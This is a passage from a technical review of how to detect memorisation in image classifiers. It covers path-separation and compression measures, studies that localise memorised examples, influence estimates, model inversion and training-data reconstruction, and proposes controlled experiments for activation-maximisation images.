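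2. Call the connection significant if the size of this product exceeds n times the sum of all the products for that unit, where n is the number of inputs.
3. For each class, work out the share of images for which the connection is significant.
4. Compare these shares between classes.

If a connection is significant for a share p of the images in one class and a share q in another, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

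p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.76, shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.08, and equal shares give 0. Khaitan and Banerjee call significant connections "significant paths" and expect them to differ clearly between classes in a network that generalises. They also calculate the entropy of each class, which is low if the same connections are significant for nearly all its images.

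For comparison, they measured the Euclidean distance between the activations of two images, averaged over pairs from different classes and over pairs from the same class. They call this the energy distance. The table gives the results for InceptionV3.

| Network | Path separation between classes | Class entropy | Activation distance, different classes | Activation distance, same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
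| Untrained | 0.0081 | 0.0426 | 13.6 | 13.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0115 | 0.0234 | 29.6 | 29.3 |
| Normal labels | 0.3650 | 0.2993 | 15.7 | 15.5 |

The normally trained network scores about 32 times as high on path separation as the random-label network, whose score is close to the untrained network's. But the random-label network scores highest by a wide margin on activation distance between classes.

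The last column explains most of this. In the random-label network, images of the same class are almost as far apart as images of different classes, so its activations are more spread out overall. The textbook definition of energy distance corrects for this by doubling the distance between classes and subtracting the distance within each. This gives about 0.46 for the untrained network, 0.63 for the random-label network and 0.37 for the normal one, so the random-label network still comes first. If we instead measure the percentage by which the distance between classes exceeds the distance within them, the untrained network comes first with 1.7%, followed by the normal one with 1.2% and the random-label one with 1.1%. None of these versions ranks the networks correctly.

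Raw activation distances are therefore a poor way to compare different networks. Comparing training and held-out images on the same unit of the same network avoids this problem, because both sets of activations have the same scale.

Two further measures did no better. The first compared the average weight–activation products of each class, and the normal network had the lowest separation. The second compared the networks' output probabilities. On this measure the normal InceptionV3 had the highest separation, at 0.0725, but an untrained vision transformer scored higher than a trained one (0.66 against 0.39). The table may also contain a misprint, because it lists the random-label InceptionV3's separation as 0.03424 between classes but 0.3499 within them, and the two values are of similar size elsewhere in that comparison. If the between-class value should be 0.3424, the random-label network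 ranks first on this measure too.

Khaitan and Banerjee repeated the main test with a small AlexNet on CIFAR-10. Path separation in the last layer was 0.0121 for the untrained network, 0.0119 for the random-label network and 0.2822 for the normal one. The values in the layer before it were 0.0208, 0.0184 and 0.1228. They also tested InceptionV3 on ImageNet-R, which contains stylised versions of ImageNet objects, such as cartoons and toys. The normal network's separation fell to 0.0635 on these images.

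### What the path measure may be detecting

The differences are too large to be rounding errors, and they appear on two datasets, but they come from only one random-label network for each of the two architectures. Khaitan and Banerjee did not train random-label versions of ResNet-50 or the vision transformer because of the computation required. The two InceptionV3 networks also came from different sources. The normal one was a public checkpoint, whereas Khaitan and Banerjee trained the random-label one themselves for 250 epochs (passes through the training data).

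They then analysed the version with the highest validation accuracy, which is a strange criterion for a random-label network because its accuracy on new images stays at chance however long it trains. The selected version could come from almost any point in training, including before the network had memorised much. They do not report its training accuracy. The larger activation distances show that this network had moved away from its starting weights, but not that it had fitted its labels.

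As printed, the rule for significant paths also records little more than whether each unit's sum is negative. Suppose a unit has three inputs with products of 2, −3 and 0.5. The sum is −0.5 and the threshold is −1.5. All three connections count as significant because their sizes can't be negative. If the products are 2, −1 and 1, the sum is 2, the threshold is 6, and no connection counts. InceptionV3's final layer has 2,048 inputs, so a positive sum would have to be tiny for any connection to count. In the final layer, these sums are the logits, apart from a constant. This would explain why exactly half of the connections in the untrained vision transformer were significant for every image.

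If the rule works this way, path separation largely measures whether images of different classes produce different patterns of positive and negative logits. We would already expect a network with chance-level test accuracy to do badly on this measure. Sorting the training images by their random labels would be a more informative test, because a network that has fitted these labels should separate the images well.

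The entropy results are also difficult to interpret. According to the text, class entropy falls markedly after normal training and low entropy is a sign of robustness, but in the table entropy rises from 0.0426 to 0.2993. It also rises on CIFAR-10, from 0.1825 to 0.4248, where the random-label network has the highest entropy (0.5077). If we divide separation by entropy, the ratio is 0.49 for the random-label InceptionV3 and 0.50 for the normally trained ResNet-50, so there is no obvious threshold that would identify memorisation in a network with a different architecture.

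The study used only natural images and fully connected layers, so it does not show how either measure would behave on synthetic images or in the convolutional layers where most comparisons with such images are made.

### Compressing a layer's activations

Collins, Bigdeli and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks*, used better controls. They trained 60 networks on CIFAR-10, ten at each of six levels of label randomisation, from none to all. All 60 reached 100% training accuracy, so differences between them could not come from some networks fitting their labels less completely.

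Their test asks how far a layer's activations can be simplified before the network starts to make mistakes. They take 50 images of one class and write the layer's activations as a matrix A with a row for each image and a column for each channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates it as

A ≈ UV

where U has k columns, V has k rows, and neither contains negative numbers. Each row of V is a pattern of channel activations, and U gives the strength of each pattern in each image. The program replaces the real activations with this approximation, runs the rest of the network and records the accuracy. It repeats this for different values of k.

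For example, if 50 photographs of bobsleds activate the same 20 channels in the same proportions, a single pattern can reproduce all their activations. If each photograph activates its own set of channels, the approximation needs 50 patterns. Collins and colleagues expected the deep layers of a generalising network to resemble the first case, because such a network should respond similarly to images of the same class.

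In the early layers, networks with partly random labels behaved like normal ones. In the middle and later convolutional layers, networks with more random labels needed more patterns to keep their accuracy. Just before the output, the networks became more similar again because they all had to group images with the same label. With completely random labels, these stages moved to earlier layers. Such a network is therefore atypical as well as extreme, and a test calibrated only on it could be applied to the wrong layers of an ordinary network.

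The perfect training accuracy suggests that the batches followed the training labels. If so, the 50 images of one "class" show unrelated objects when the network was trained on random labels. Collins and colleagues show that mixed batches need more patterns in any network, so part of the difference could come from the choice of images.

A second experiment avoids this objection. It used 96 networks trained on the true labels with different batch sizes, weight decay and optimisers. A network's tolerance of compression correlated at −0.82 with its generalisation error, so networks that tolerated more compression tended to generalise better. The correlation was −0.61 for tolerance of randomly removed channels. In three further training runs, tolerance of compression peaked at almost the same time as test error reached its minimum.

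The opposite experiment, removing the main patterns that many images share and keeping the rest, did the most damage to networks trained on true labels. Removing random channels, however, did less damage to these networks than to memorising ones. Testing for memorisation by removing units will therefore give different results depending on how the units are chosen.

### Late layers or scattered channels

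Knowing which units store memorised examples would be useful for activation maximisation, but two studies reach opposite conclusions. Both trained networks on data with some wrong labels, so each network had correctly labelled images to learn from and mislabelled ones to memorise.

In *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) measured how easily a flat boundary could separate the classes in each layer, using 50 images from each of 100 classes. Separation is easier if the activations for each class form a compact cloud. The researchers grouped the mislabelled images separately by the random labels used in training and by their true labels, and repeated the analysis with ten random seeds.

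When test accuracy peaked, the mislabelled images, grouped by true label, looked just like test images in every layer. The network gave many of them their correct label, although it had been trained to give a wrong one. By the end of training, the last layers had regrouped these images by their random labels and mixed up the true classes, while the early layers had hardly changed. Stephenson and colleagues then reset the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 to its weights from earlier in training and changed nothing else. This restored more than 90% of the best test accuracy.

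Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, dispute that memorisation happens mainly in the last layers. They mislabelled 10% of the training images, reset single layers, and checked whether the network still gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels. Resetting the last layers had little effect. In another experiment, they reset one layer completely and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with all other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though the new layer had never trained on those images. The other layers must have contained enough information to produce the wrong labels.

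They then looked for individual channels by testing 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images. For each image, a program repeatedly switched off the channel that mattered most for that image and least for others, until the network's answer changed. This took an average of 5.1 channels for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. In both groups, the channels were spread similarly over several layers. Mislabelled images might need fewer channels switched off partly because the network's answers for them are less certain, so any disturbance would change those answers sooner. But switching off their channels also did less damage to the network's performance on other images, which suggests that these channels are more specific.

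| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main network and data | VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 |
| Wrong labels | Various shares, including 50% | 10% in most experiments |
| What they measured | How each layer groups images | Which layers and channels the answer depends on |
| Outcome after resetting a layer | Test accuracy | Accuracy on mislabelled training images |
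| Where they place memorisation | Last layers | A few channels in many layers |

The results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions. A few channels in early layers could carry the details that distinguish one image from all others, and later layers could use these details to put the image in the wrong group. The geometry of a whole early layer would hardly change, because it depends on all the channels. Test accuracy can also recover after a reset even if the network still has its mislabelled images memorised. The training method matters too, since Anagnostidis and colleagues found that networks trained with augmentation fitted random labels only in the last layers.

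It therefore makes sense to search on channels throughout a network, and high UnitMem scores in all parts of an encoder also support this. The channels that Maini and colleagues' program selects for a particular training image are good candidates.

Maini and colleagues also developed a way to decide in advance which channels will memorise. Their "example-tied dropout" keeps some channels active throughout training and activates others only for particular training images. After training on CIFAR-10, the network gave 99.3% of the mislabelled images their wrong training labels. Switching off the image-specific channels reduced this to 3.1%, while test accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, and most of the affected images were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset. These networks would make a useful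 control for activation maximisation, because the researcher knows which channels store individual images.

### Selective neurons in networks that generalise

A neuron that responds to only a few images of its class can look as if it has memorised them. *Towards Understanding The Winner-Take-Most Behavior Of Neural Network Representations* (Peiffer, Carbonnelle and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) shows that this selectivity can also develop in networks that generalise.

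Their inputs are artificial vectors of 500 numbers. Each vector contains random noise and one of 30 patterns, and each pattern has five active entries. The patterns belong to two classes. A network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has to learn the classes without being told which pattern an input contains.

With moderate noise (a standard deviation of 0.4), the neurons with the most influence on the output specialised. Each started out responding slightly more to some patterns of a class than to others, and training increased the difference. Some neurons ended up separating patterns of the same class more strongly than patterns of different classes. Other neurons covered the patterns that these missed. When Peiffer and colleagues removed the non-linear step, used a single hidden neuron or reduced the noise, the specialisation disappeared and accuracy was only about 80%.

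Activation maximisation on one of these neurons would show only a small part of a class, such as bobsleds seen from the front. The neuron responds to the same patterns in new inputs, so this narrowness would not be a sign of memorisation.

The study also includes a network trained with a noise level of 1.2, which it describes as obscuring the patterns and leading to memorisation. If each active entry adds 1 to the input, a pattern's signal in the best possible detector is 5.6 standard deviations above the noise at the lower noise level and 1.9 at the higher one. In the noisier case, the most influential neuron responded visibly differently to the patterns of new inputs during training. But this comparison covers only one neuron in each network, and the networks trained on different inputs. It also lacks a network trained on random labels, so it is weaker evidence about memorisation than about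 what selectivity looks like when a network generalises.

### Small models that store data points

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, examined models small enough for their entire internal state to fit on a page. It showed how a network can change from storing training examples to learning features as the dataset grows.

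Each input is a list of 10,000 features, and each feature has a 99.9% chance of being zero, so about ten are active at a time. The inputs are scaled to length 1. The model compresses an input x to just two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a matrix of weights, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W has one column for each feature. Since h and each column of W consist of two numbers, they can be drawn as arrows on paper.

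With very few training examples, the arrows for the examples point to the corners of a regular polygon, such as a pentagon for five examples, while the arrows for the features form a disordered cloud. With many thousands of examples, five features form a pentagon and the model largely ignores the other 9,995, while the examples form a disordered cloud. Between these extremes the arrangement is messy, and as the number of examples grows, the error on new data rises and then falls.

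To follow this change, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of the available space each training example takes up:

D(i) = |h(i)|² / Σ [u(i)·h(j)]²

where u(i) is an arrow of length 1 in the direction of h(i) and the sum runs over all training examples j. For T examples in a regular polygon, D is 2/T. The same formula works for features, so the two can be compared directly.

The polygons also show what activation maximisation would find. Suppose the training examples are at right angles to one another, as sparse inputs nearly are, and nothing remains of the random starting weights. We then search for the non-negative input of length 1 that produces the longest arrow in the direction of one example's arrow. The result is a mixture of all examples whose arrows are less than 90 degrees from that direction, each weighted by the cosine of its angle. With five training examples, the chosen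 example makes up 84% of the mixture, measured by squared length, and its two neighbours share the rest. With 30, it makes up only 13% of a mixture of 15 examples, none of which is easy to recognise.

If the model has instead learned a pentagon of features, the same search returns one feature with traces of two others. Both results come from the same kind of geometry, and the search doesn't show whether it has found features or stored examples. Testing the model on new inputs can distinguish the two, because new inputs contain the features but almost nothing of the stored examples.

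Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the experiments and published his results alongside the study. He found that the models began to learn features once each feature had appeared about ten times in the training data. This change happened at a different dataset size in his models than in the original ones, and nobody could explain why. He also repeated a single example five times in a set of 30,000. The model then stored this example alongside four features, in the place a fifth feature would otherwise have taken. A model can therefore represent features and a memorised example at the same time, and duplicates in the training data make this more likely.

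It is unclear how far these results apply to real networks. As a first step, the study includes a network with 512 hidden units trained on handwritten digits. Measured with a modified version of D, most training examples took up about the same amount of space, but a few odd-looking digits took up almost 100 times as much. The network may have memorised these digits, but the study did not retrain it without them to check.

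### Synthetic images from random-label networks

No published study appears to compare synthetic images from random-label networks with those from normal and untrained networks. Geirhos and colleagues did not apply their layer-by-layer check to a network that had memorised random labels.

The closest precedent is *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016), which compared synthetic images from networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs with those from networks trained on cut-up, recoloured or blurred ones. It changed the training images, but a test for memorisation has to keep the images and change the labels.

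The missing experiment would not need unusual resources if it used small photographs. It could proceed as follows:

1. Train ten networks each with 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% random labels, using the same architecture, the same images and no augmentation. Keep ten untrained networks too.
2. Stop each network when it reaches 99% training accuracy, and ignore validation accuracy.
3. Make synthetic images for the class outputs and for a random selection of channels in every layer, with the same range of regularisation strengths for all networks.
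4. Compare each synthetic image's activation with those of training and held-out images, in standard deviations.
5. Calculate path similarity in each layer.
6. Ask people who do not know which network an image came from to sort the images into groups.

In a CIFAR-10 network with random labels, the class output called "frog" is trained to respond to about 5,000 unrelated photographs. If a linear unit stores n unrelated examples equally, each makes up 1/n of the synthetic input, or 0.02% here. Even a perfect search would then return something that looks like noise. With only ten images per label, the share is 10%, and traces of individual photographs might be visible. The experiment should therefore vary the number of images per label.

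In a random-label network, the reference for path similarity must also change to the training images that share a random label. In early layers, these images are no more similar to one another than to any other images, so the normalised score is meaningless there and only the raw similarities are usable. Held-out images have no correct label in such a network, and Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found that independently trained random-label networks classify these images differently.

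A difference between whole networks could come from memorisation or from the general quality of their features. Randomising the labels within only half of the classes would help separate these causes, because both kinds of output would draw on the same earlier layers. For example, a researcher could train one network on CIFAR-100 with true labels for 50 classes and shuffled labels for the other 50, then compare the synthetic images for the two groups.

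## Tracing the pattern back to training examples

A memorised pattern comes from particular training photographs, so a researcher who suspects memorisation can try to find them. The simplest method is to look for the training images most similar to the synthetic image. A stronger test is to retrain the network without those images and see whether the pattern disappears.

### Nearest neighbours

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* compares each synthetic image with the closest training images of the same class, found by Euclidean distance both in pixels and in the activations of eight layers. The paper reports no evidence of memorised training images, but this was judged by eye, without distances from held-out images for comparison.

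In a large training set, the image closest to a synthetic bobsled will probably show a sled on ice whether or not the network has memorised anything. A useful baseline is therefore the distance from each held-out image to its nearest training image. If these distances lie between 30 and 45 for held-out bobsleds, a synthetic image at 38 is unremarkable, but one at 12 is far closer to a training photograph than new photographs normally are.

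This baseline can mislead when the synthetic image is blurry. For example, if the 3,072 numbers in a 32 by 32 pixel colour image vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, two such images are typically about 19.6 apart, but a plain grey image is only about 13.9 from each of them. The grey image is closer to the training set than any held-out image, although it contains no pattern. Smoothing during the search also brings synthetic images closer to the training set, while very high contrast moves them further away.

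A researcher can test for memorisation by measuring the distance from the synthetic image to equal numbers of training and held-out images. A grey image is about equally far from both sets. Without memorisation, the nearest image should be a training image about half the time. If a researcher makes one synthetic image for each of 100 classes and the nearest image is a training image in 65 cases, that is three standard deviations above the expected 50.

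This comparison can detect very small effects. In the earlier linear example, the unit's weights are the average of its training examples. With ten training examples, the synthetic input has an average cosine similarity of 0.33 with training examples of its class and 0.03 with held-out ones. With 1,000, the values are 0.104 and 0.095, a difference too small to see. But among 500 training and 500 held-out examples of the class, the most similar one would still come from the training set about 97% of the time.

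The result also depends on how distance is measured. Moving a photograph by a few pixels can put it far from the original in pixel space, although the content is the same. Activations change less under such shifts, but near the output all images of a class are close together and neighbours may share nothing but the class, so it is best to report results from several layers. Comparing whole images will probably miss a match if the synthetic image contains only a fragment of a photograph, such as the lettering on the advertising board. A search over small patches, with the same held-out baseline, is more likely to find it. A synthetic image that mixes many training images may have no close neighbour, so an unsuccessful search is only weak evidence against memorisation.

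### Retraining without the suspected images

Similarity does not show that a photograph caused the pattern. To test this, a researcher can retrain the network without the photograph:

1. List the suspected images, including the nearest neighbours, the training images that activate the target unit most, and any near-duplicates of either.
2. Train several networks on the full training set, several without the suspected images, and several without an equal number of random images from the same class. Use different random seeds within each group.
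3. Make new synthetic images for the same class output in every network, with the same settings.
4. Ask people who do not know which network an image came from whether it contains the pattern.

The random removals show how much the synthetic image changes simply because the class has fewer examples. Several seeds are needed because a pattern can disappear by chance. Suppose the pattern appears in every network trained with the suspected images and in none trained without them. If the images made no difference, the probability of this result would be at most 1 in 20 with three networks in each group, and at most 1 in 252 with five.

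If the pattern remains, other training images may support it, or the list of suspected images may be incomplete. If it disappears, it depended on the removed images, but it could still be useful on new data, like the upside-down bobsled.

The test is easiest for class outputs, which have the same meaning in every network. A hidden channel usually has no obvious counterpart after retraining. In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from the activations of a whole layer. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a random tenth of ImageNet and probed for snakes and for boundaries between finely detailed and smooth regions. They used a method called TRAK to estimate how much each training image had contributed to the probes' outputs. They then removed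 the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-ranked images, retrained the networks and trained new probes.

The probes' accuracy did not change. Konz and colleagues conclude that the networks learned these concepts from many images and did not depend on a few special ones. But the new probes still trained on the original concept images, including any that the retrained networks had not seen, so a probe could have learned to recognise snakes from general-purpose features. The validation set for the boundaries had only 20 images, so each error would change the accuracy by 5 percentage points. The study also did not examine synthetic images. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses a different attribution method with a similar aim on a vision transformer that recognises individual gorillas.

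The rankings can also show what a probe responds to. When Konz and colleagues restricted the snake probes to a few units, almost all of the highest- and lowest-ranked images had a honeycomb texture that looked like scales, so these probes may have been detecting the texture rather than the animal.

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* describes an experiment that comes closer to a removal test on synthetic images. For some classes, the synthetic images did not show the whole object in a typical view. To find out why, the researchers moved all typical-view photographs from five of these classes into new classes and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes. Only 2% of the school bus photographs and 18% of the cup photographs showed a typical view.

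The synthetic images for the new school bus class showed whole buses with wheels and windows, while those for the original classes looked much as they had before. The choice of training photographs therefore affects the synthetic image, but removing a small group need not change it. The experiment used only one retrained network. If the original class had about 1,300 photographs, 2% is 26, which data augmentation then expanded to about 1,300. A class output trained on so few originals would be a good place to look for memorised content, but the paper reports no nearest-neighbour search for these images.

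### Influence estimates

Retraining several networks for every suspected image is expensive. Feldman and Zhang estimated the effects of all training images at once from the networks they had trained on random 70% subsets. The influence of training image i on test image j is

infl(i, j) = P(correct on j, trained with i) − P(correct on j, trained without i)

The memorisation score is the special case in which j is the training image itself.

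If the ImageNet networks classify a test image correctly half the time, chance alone gives differences with a standard deviation of about 0.024. Feldman and Zhang counted a training image and a test image as a pair only if they belonged to the same class, the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and its influence on the test image was at least 0.15. The table shows how many pairs they found, including on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

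| Dataset | Pairs | Test images affected | Share of test set | Affected by only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Most of the affected test images depended strongly on just one training image, as one would expect from Feldman and Zhang's explanation about rare kinds of image. The estimates are fairly stable. Two separate sets of 2,000 networks for CIFAR-100 gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs of training and test images, and about 82% of the pairs from each set of networks also appeared in the other.

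The same approach could work for synthetic images. A researcher would make a synthetic bobsled for every network and compare how often the pattern appears with and without a given photograph in the training set. One batch of networks would be enough to test all suspected photographs. Recording the logit of a single synthetic image in each network would take less computation, but an image made for one network may produce little response in others.

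Duplicates make both influence and memorisation harder to detect, because a network trained without one copy may still train on another. If two copies of a photograph each have a 30% chance of being left out, both are missing from only about 9% of the networks. With three copies, the share is 2.7%, or 54 networks out of 2,000, and with 20 copies practically every network trains on at least one. Researchers should therefore group near-duplicates first and leave out whole groups.

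Like the memorisation score, influence on accuracy can miss content that a network has stored but does not need for its answer. Comparing logits or the synthetic images would be more sensitive.

When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer, training was 720 times as fast, but most of the 457 high-influence pairs they found on CIFAR-100 showed no visual similarity. Fast estimates are therefore best used to choose which training examples to test by actually removing them. Feldman and Zhang also published their estimates for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, so anyone using these datasets can look up a suspected photograph without training a model.

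### Model inversion

Model inversion, which Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart described in 2015, is a privacy attack that uses a network's outputs to reconstruct what a class looks like. Many versions use a form of activation maximisation, searching for an input with a high class score. If each class of a face-recognition network is one person, the result may resemble that person.

Attacks that search for a face with a high class score tend to produce a typical face for the class rather than a copy of one photograph. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) describes their aim as reconstructing class representatives. All photographs of the person contribute to the same score, so the search favours whatever raises it most, often something that many of the photographs share. A single photograph is more likely to emerge if the class contains few others.

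An image's apparent resemblance to training examples may be false. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (2025) gives examples of synthetic faces that an evaluation network assigned to the target person with high confidence, although they lacked that person's facial features. A second classifier's agreement is therefore not enough to show that an image contains anything from the training photographs.

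### Reconstructing individual training images

Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, recovered individual training images by a different route. Their method relies on a theorem about networks with two classes, labelled +1 and −1. If such a network meets certain technical conditions, has learned to classify all its training examples correctly and continues to train, its weights approach the following form, apart from their overall scale:

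θ = λ(1)y(1)g(1) + … + λ(n)y(n)g(n)

Here θ is the list of the network's weights, y(i) is the label of example i, and g(i) is the gradient of the network's output for that example with respect to the weights. The multipliers λ(i) are never negative, and are zero except for the examples closest to the decision boundary. The program starts with random images and multipliers and adjusts both until the right-hand side matches the actual weights.

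For a linear unit, g(i) is the training input, so the weights are a weighted sum of inputs. Many different sets of inputs have the same sum, so the weights alone can't identify the right set. In a network with hidden layers, the gradient depends on the image in a more complicated way and provides one equation for every weight. The network that Haim and colleagues trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images had about 4.1 million weights, while the images contained about 1.5 million numbers. Activation maximisation uses much less of this information because it maximises only one output.

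The conditions favoured reconstruction. The networks had three fully connected layers and learned to distinguish animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 or odd from even digits in MNIST. They trained for a million passes through the data, with very small starting weights in the first layer. With 500 training images, test accuracy was 77.6% on CIFAR-10 and 88.0% on MNIST, so these networks had also learned something that generalised.

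Haim and colleagues ran the reconstruction 100 times for each network, producing 100,000 candidates for 500 training images. For each dataset, they show the 45 candidates most similar to a training image and describe them as very similar to the originals but slightly noisy. Choosing candidates this way requires access to the training set. It also makes a held-out baseline important, since the best of 100,000 candidates may resemble some photograph by chance.

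Haim and colleagues also compared their method with searching for inputs that maximise or minimise the network's output. For a network trained on 20 points in a plane, their method recovered all 20 points, while the output search recovered 7. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, their method recovered dozens of individual images, while the output search produced noisy or blurry images typical of a class. Only examples close to the decision boundary gave good reconstructions. Larger training sets made reconstruction harder, as did convolutional networks, which they left for future research.

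*Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* extends the method to more than two classes. It also shows that weight decay makes reconstruction possible from networks with ordinary starting weights.

### How far reconstruction scales

Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, propose that a whole training set becomes recoverable when the number of parameters is well above d × n, where d is the number of values in each image and n is the number of images. A network needs only about n parameters to fit the labels. For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the thresholds are 307,200 parameters for recovering the images and 100 for fitting the labels.

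They prove parts of this rule for a simplified model in which only the last layer trains. In experiments on ordinary networks, they counted the weights in the last layer. A two-layer network with four times the threshold number of these weights gave reconstructions of 100 CIFAR-10 images that looked the same as the originals. With ten classes, a network that size needs 122,880 hidden units. They tested deep residual networks, the family that includes ResNet-50, on only ten images. The method also requires the last layer's weights from before training, which an outsider would rarely have.

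The last layer of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet has about 2.05 million weights. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, d × n reaches that number at about 14 images, while the training set has 1.28 million. Iurada and colleagues suspect that an entire dataset can't be recovered when the number of parameters is far below the threshold. They add that a network could still memorise some examples, particularly outliers. A single unusual photograph, the most relevant case for a suspicious synthetic image, might therefore still be recoverable.

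*Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports small experiments in which reconstructions of 100 data points improved as networks became wider. Extensions to larger pretrained models exist, but the experiments described here do not show that anyone can recover ImageNet photographs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

A reconstruction that satisfies the equation may also be wrong. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Prior, No Leakage* that if two training examples have the same label and activate the same neurons, replacing them with a weighted average can leave the equation satisfied. Splitting one example into two can also leave it satisfied. In an experiment with 500 artificial training points, searches from different starting distances matched the weights about equally well, with final losses between 330 and 332,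 but some ended much further from the real points than others.

They then trained a network on CIFAR images after adding a constant to all pixel values, and ran the search without information about this shift. With a shift of 0.5, the reconstructions resembled averages of several training images, and with a shift of 5 they failed completely. An attacker does not usually have this problem with ordinary photographs, because their range of pixel values is public. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) likewise notes that recovering the true images is not guaranteed when little is known about them in advance.

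Haim and colleagues found that longer training improved reconstructions, whereas Refael and colleagues conclude that it makes networks less vulnerable. Their assumptions differ, because the proofs by Refael and colleagues exclude prior knowledge such as the range of pixel values, which Haim and colleagues used.

Despite these limits, the comparison on CIFAR-10 and MNIST is relevant to activation maximisation. Researchers could recover individual training images from the weights, but maximising the output of the same kind of network did not reveal them. A network may therefore have stored training content even if the synthetic image contains none that is recognisable.

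### Content from the image generator

If the search for strongly activating images uses an image generator, a close match with a training photograph may come from the generator instead of the classifier. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, the generator had learned to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from the activations of CaffeNet, an early classifier trained on the same collection. CaffeNet was also the main network the paper studied.

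To test how much the generator determined the result, the researchers used their networks trained on both ordinary photographs and ones that had been cut up, recoloured or blurred. Each network had 1,000 classes of each kind. With the same generator, the synthetic images for the altered classes showed the corresponding changes.

The classifier therefore influenced the layout, colours and sharpness of the images. But the experiment does not show where finer content comes from. A generator that had memorised a particular advertising board could still reproduce the board, with colours influenced by the classifier.

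Another experiment suggests that the generator also makes images easier to recognise. The researchers trained one network on 10% of ImageNet and another on 25%. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but their validation accuracy was 20.2% and 31.5% respectively. Their synthetic images were still recognisable, though worse than those of a network trained on all of ImageNet, which had a validation accuracy of 57.4%. A recognisable image from a generator is therefore weak evidence that the classifier generalises well.

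A simple control would be to repeat the search with an untrained classifier of the same architecture, keeping the generator, the number of steps and the limits on the generator's code the same. If the advertising board appears in these images too, the trained classifier is not necessary to produce it. However, the untrained classifier may lead the search to codes that produce only meaningless shapes, so it would help to add images made from the codes of held-out photographs and compare all the sets with the training images in the same way.

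This control shows what the generator produces without guidance from a trained classifier, but a trained classifier might steer the generator towards a memorised photograph it would otherwise rarely produce. To test whether the pattern comes from the generator or the classifier, a researcher can train each with and without the suspected photographs. If the generator depends on another network's features, as it did on CaffeNet's, the researcher must also train that network without them. The table shows when the pattern should appear.

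| Generator trained with suspects | Classifier trained with suspects | Pattern comes from classifier | Pattern comes from generator | Pattern requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Appears | Appears | Appears |
| Yes | No | Absent | Appears | Absent |
| No | Yes | Appears | Absent | Absent |
| No | No | Absent | Absent | Absent |

The last column covers the case where the classifier has memorised the advertising board. The generator can draw the board only if its training data also included the board. If it didn't, a search without a generator might still find traces of the board in the classifier.

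## Testing the image on independently trained networks

Testing the synthetic image on other networks doesn't require the researcher to identify suspect photographs first, as retraining without them does. The image should also activate the "bobsled" output of separately trained networks if its pattern comes from the data, but not if the pattern is specific to one network.

This test shows less if both networks trained on the same photographs. Even with different starting weights, both could have memorised the same advertising board. An image that activates both networks is not specific to one training run, but its pattern could still come from a single photograph. To rule that out, the second network has to train on different photographs from the same source.

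### Agreement after learning and after memorising

Attri and Guth measured how far separately trained networks agree. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and another 20 with one fixed set of random labels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights. For each image they calculated

disagreement = H(average of all predictions) − average of H(single prediction)

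where a prediction is the list of ten class probabilities and H is its entropy, which is 0 for a certain answer and grows with uncertainty. If one network is certain of "frog" and another of "truck", each prediction has an entropy of 0 but their average has an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 1 bit. If both networks give each of the two classes 50%, the disagreement is 0, because they are uncertain in the same way.

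The true-label networks disagreed little on either training or test images. By the end of training, the random-label networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, however, they became both more confident and more likely to disagree as training went on. They still disagreed somewhat less than expected if each network had picked a class independently. A third group, trained on images of random pixels, disagreed almost as much as independent picks would.

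This result shows that random-label networks do not all give a new image the label of the closest training photograph, using the same measure of closeness. If they did, they would agree on new images too. Networks that memorised the same photographs can evidently respond very differently to other images, including synthetic ones. A memorised pattern may therefore fail to transfer even to a network that memorised the same examples.

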